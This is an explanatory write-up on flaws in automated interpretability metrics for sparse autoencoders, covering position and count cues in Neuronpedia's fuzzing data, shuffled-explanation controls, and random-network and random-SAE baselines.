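| Explanation-free rule | The scorer, with a rule that ignores the explanation and the words | The test items give away the answers |
| Shuffled explanations | Each explanation, with one written for another feature | The scorer doesn't need the right explanation |
| Random transformer | The subject model's weights, with random numbers | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
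| Partly random SAE | Some of the SAE's weights, with fixed random numbers | The score doesn't depend on training those weights |

### Marks that give away the answer

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tests explanation-free rules on public scoring data. These rules can use a token's position, the marks in a passage and the order of the passages, but not the explanation or the text.

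Neuronpedia keeps the results of fuzzing tests, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen randomly sampled 500 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. These features had 1,001 stored runs in total. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had each scored 500 of the runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored one. A feature usually has 20 activating passages and five others, each 17 tokens long.

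Neuronpedia's code cuts each activating passage around its strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of activating passages. The marks cover the strongly active tokens, so they nearly always include the centre. In the other passages, the code marks random positions, but it restarts its random number generator each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places, which almost never include the centre. For the "stop" feature, "stop" would be marked in the middle of nearly every activating passage.

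A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The LLM scorers averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

A judge can also tell the two kinds of passage apart by counting the marks. EleutherAI designed its fuzzing test to prevent this, but Neuronpedia's version of the code sets the number of marks differently for each kind. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In the others, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in an average activating passage, rounded up. Activating passages average 1.9 marks and the others average 3.6. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

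Chen found similar cues in other fuzzing data:

| Test passages | Position rule | Count rule | LLM scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 17 tokens | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 127 tokens | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current code, 32 tokens | 0.978 | 0.944 | not scored |

The Gemma passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the position rule barely beats guessing, but the count rule still works. These results cover only 12 features. EleutherAI's current code doesn't centre the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in wrongly marked passages, and only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. The code also shows the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it later uses for scoring. SAEBench's passages have no marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

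How well any rule based on marks can do depends on how differently the two kinds of passage are marked:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between activating and non-activating passages in the probability of any set of mark patterns. Suppose every non-activating passage has four marks, as do 6% of activating ones. The difference is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the best rule based on the count scores ½ × 1.94 = 0.97. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.50. A researcher could make the distributions match by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this repair but didn't implement it.

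### Did the LLM scorers use the marks?

Neuronpedia stores the passages, activations and verdicts, but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If Chen inferred the wrong version, the marks in non-activating passages could be in different places. With an average of 3.6 marks placed at random among 17 tokens, about a fifth of these passages would have a mark in the centre, and the rule would wrongly accept them. Its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.880, which is still above the LLM average of 0.838, but the rule would beat the LLM on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance. The count rule's 0.969 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

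A rule's success also doesn't mean that the LLMs followed it. If they had relied on the centre mark, they should have scored close to 0.98. Chen tested three LLM scorers on passages where relying on the centre mark would give the wrong answer, but there were only 16 per scorer, drawn from 50 features. In 11 of them, the feature was active but the centre had no mark. The scorers correctly accepted nine or ten of these, compared with only 69% to 79% of the activating passages that had a mark in the centre. All three also correctly rejected the five non-activating passages with a mark in the centre. These results show no sign that the scorers used the mark's position, although 16 passages are too few to rule out a small effect.

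The evidence is less clear on whether the LLMs relied on counting. They tended to do better on features where the count rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or both the LLMs and the rule may do better on features that activate sharply on one or two tokens.

### Finding the right passage without the right token

A different weakness of simulation scores is that a rule can outscore GPT-4's simulator without using an explanation. OpenAI's test sets mix a neuron's top passages with random ones, and its published files list the five top passages first. Chen tried predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, this rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The rule did better than GPT-4 on 287 of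 the neurons.

Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so the rule's score is somewhat optimistic. GPT-4 also can't have used the order of the passages, because it wasn't given that order. But the result shows how much of a pooled score can come from just recognising the right passages.

A pooled correlation can be split into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

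Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

Take the two five-word passages used earlier to explain pooling. The true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 in the first and all 0 in the second, which makes η 0.42. The table compares two simulators that both predict 0 throughout the second passage:

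| Prediction for the first passage | Within passages | Between passages | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

A simulator that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most η. In OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. A simulator would need to know the true average activation of every passage to reach this limit, so a real scorer couldn't be expected to match it.

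The split also helps compare simulators. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, scored higher than GPT-4. Differences within passages accounted for only 0.010 of that lead and differences between passages for 0.027, so Jev was mainly better at telling which passages activate a neuron.

### Random offsets and shuffled explanations

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each feature got five passages with an activation at a random position, and usually five random passages. Guessing the same position for every feature then gave a correlation of at most 0.015 with the activations. An earlier attempt joined four of Neuronpedia's short passages, which only moved the peaks to the centres of the four pieces. Guessing those four positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

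GPT-2's activations change a great deal if the text lacks the special token that marks its beginning. Chen's recomputed activations on the stored passages had a median correlation of 0.978 with Neuronpedia's when the token was included, but 0.082 when it was left out. Another laboratory that left out the token would be scoring explanations against activations almost unrelated to Neuronpedia's.

On the new passages, two scorers ran simulations with the right explanations and with explanations taken from other features:

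| Scorer | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation | Features where the right one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Both scorers clearly used the explanations. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Llama's result is useful because anyone can download the model and repeat the test, while Jev's developer doesn't disclose how Jev works or what it was trained on.

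Shuffling explanations rules out the possibility that a score comes from the passages alone. Random explanations did no better than guessing in the fuzzing tests by Paulo and colleagues, which suggests that their judge wasn't relying on the marks. But a flawed explanation can easily beat a shuffled one. "The word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation for the "stop" feature, yet it would score far better than one about recipes.

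Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it falls when the explanations are shuffled and also beats the best rule that ignores the explanation. The second condition seems too strict. On Neuronpedia's original passages, predicting activity only on the centre token gives a correlation of about 0.72, far above Jev's 0.478. But Jev kept only 6% of its score when the explanations were shuffled, so nearly all of that score depended on having the right explanation. The centre-token result shows that the test data are flawed, and shuffling tests whether a particular scorer relied on that flaw.

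### Do the cues change which features look best?

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and it dropped for 44 of the 49 features. The position cue may not be the cause, because the new passages are longer and half of them are random, compared with a fifth of the stored ones.

Before running the analysis, Chen set a test for whether the cue distorts the order of the features. Jev's scores on the stored passages would have to correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new passages. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's scores on the new passages, so the condition wasn't met. The order changed somewhat between the two sets of passages, but the test doesn't show that the cue was responsible.

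This is only weakly reassuring, because the test could easily miss a moderate distortion. On artificial scores that mixed the two influences, it detected no problem until the cropping had a weight of 0.6. It also covers only one scorer and one SAE. A comparison of alternative explanations for the same feature was inconclusive, because ten passages per feature were too few for Jev to rank the explanations reliably.

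The cues may be a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small language model to predict which tokens activate a feature in Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the passages with random offsets, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193. The model without explanations still received the text, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features, as well as where the peak usually is. Anyone who trains a simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, can check for this by training a second one without explanations.

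### Features of an untrained network

The subject models discussed so far were all trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores would drop for untrained models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first version had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. The third was the Pythia model before training.

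Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, and the researchers computed the AUC. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A high average score therefore isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Heap and colleagues also tested a case that should fail. They replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise each time the token occurred, so two occurrences of "stop" had nothing in common. These features scored close to 0.50, which rules out that Llama was simply using the marks. Their scoring code was based on EleutherAI's and may have had the fixed mark position that Chen found, but a judge relying on that cue would have scored well on the noise features too.

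The scores are probably high because a random network still treats two occurrences of the same word alike, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. For example, one feature of a random network activates on "record", and its explanation, which correctly names that word, has an AUC of 0.969. The score validly measures how well the explanation fits the feature, but it does not measure whether training produced the feature.

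The explanation for another random-network feature is worse. It names the token "ol", often at the end of a word, but the feature's top passages contain "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The explanation still has an AUC of 0.926. Perhaps the feature also activates on "ol" elsewhere, or perhaps Llama classified any marked word ending as a match.

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores missed by measuring the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens, which is low if the feature responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. High entropy alone isn't enough to distinguish a trained model's features, because the noise features had it too. The random models lacked features with both high entropy and a high score, such as a feature in a trained model that responds to many different numbers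 in addresses and has an AUC of 0.957.

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated scores did separate trained from random single-layer models. This is consistent with the results for the smallest Pythia model, whose random versions scored relatively low. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language is a special case, because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, which are already separate at the input. In chess, no single input token stands for a concept such as a knight fork.

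If the researchers are right, the problem is worst for features that respond to one word, and a random baseline is most useful for checking claims about abstract features. The experiments used one family of models and one explainer, and the researchers repeated the training with several random seeds only for the smallest model. They say average scores fail to show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

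### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their experiments therefore test whether training the SAE matters, not whether training the model does. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
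|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The direction each feature adds to the reconstruction | When the feature activates |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | The same direction, within a cosine similarity of 0.8 | When the feature activates, and part of its direction |
| Frozen Encoder | The direction that determines when the feature activates | The activation threshold and the direction added |

GPT-4o-mini scored 200 features from each SAE by detection, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. For the BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

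The Soft-Frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A detection score depends on which passages activate a feature, and this baseline can learn which ones do. Its directions also aren't very random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The Frozen Encoder is the better control because it fixes what each feature responds to, apart from the threshold. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so a random direction can sometimes look interpretable, but far less often than a feature from an ordinary SAE.

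The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is also hard to interpret because it comes from a single run. If scores within each SAE have a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference has a standard error of 0.012, so the true averages could be equal or a few hundredths apart.

Korznikov and colleagues also report close results on two measures that don't use explanations. The first is how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72, and the best baseline, the Frozen Decoder, scored 0.69. The second is whether editing features can change one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 here too, and the best baseline, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, scored 0.73. However, the Frozen Decoder scored only 0.55 on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.66 on prediction.

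The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three random seeds each. "Match" therefore overstates the results as a whole, though the gaps are often small. For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.
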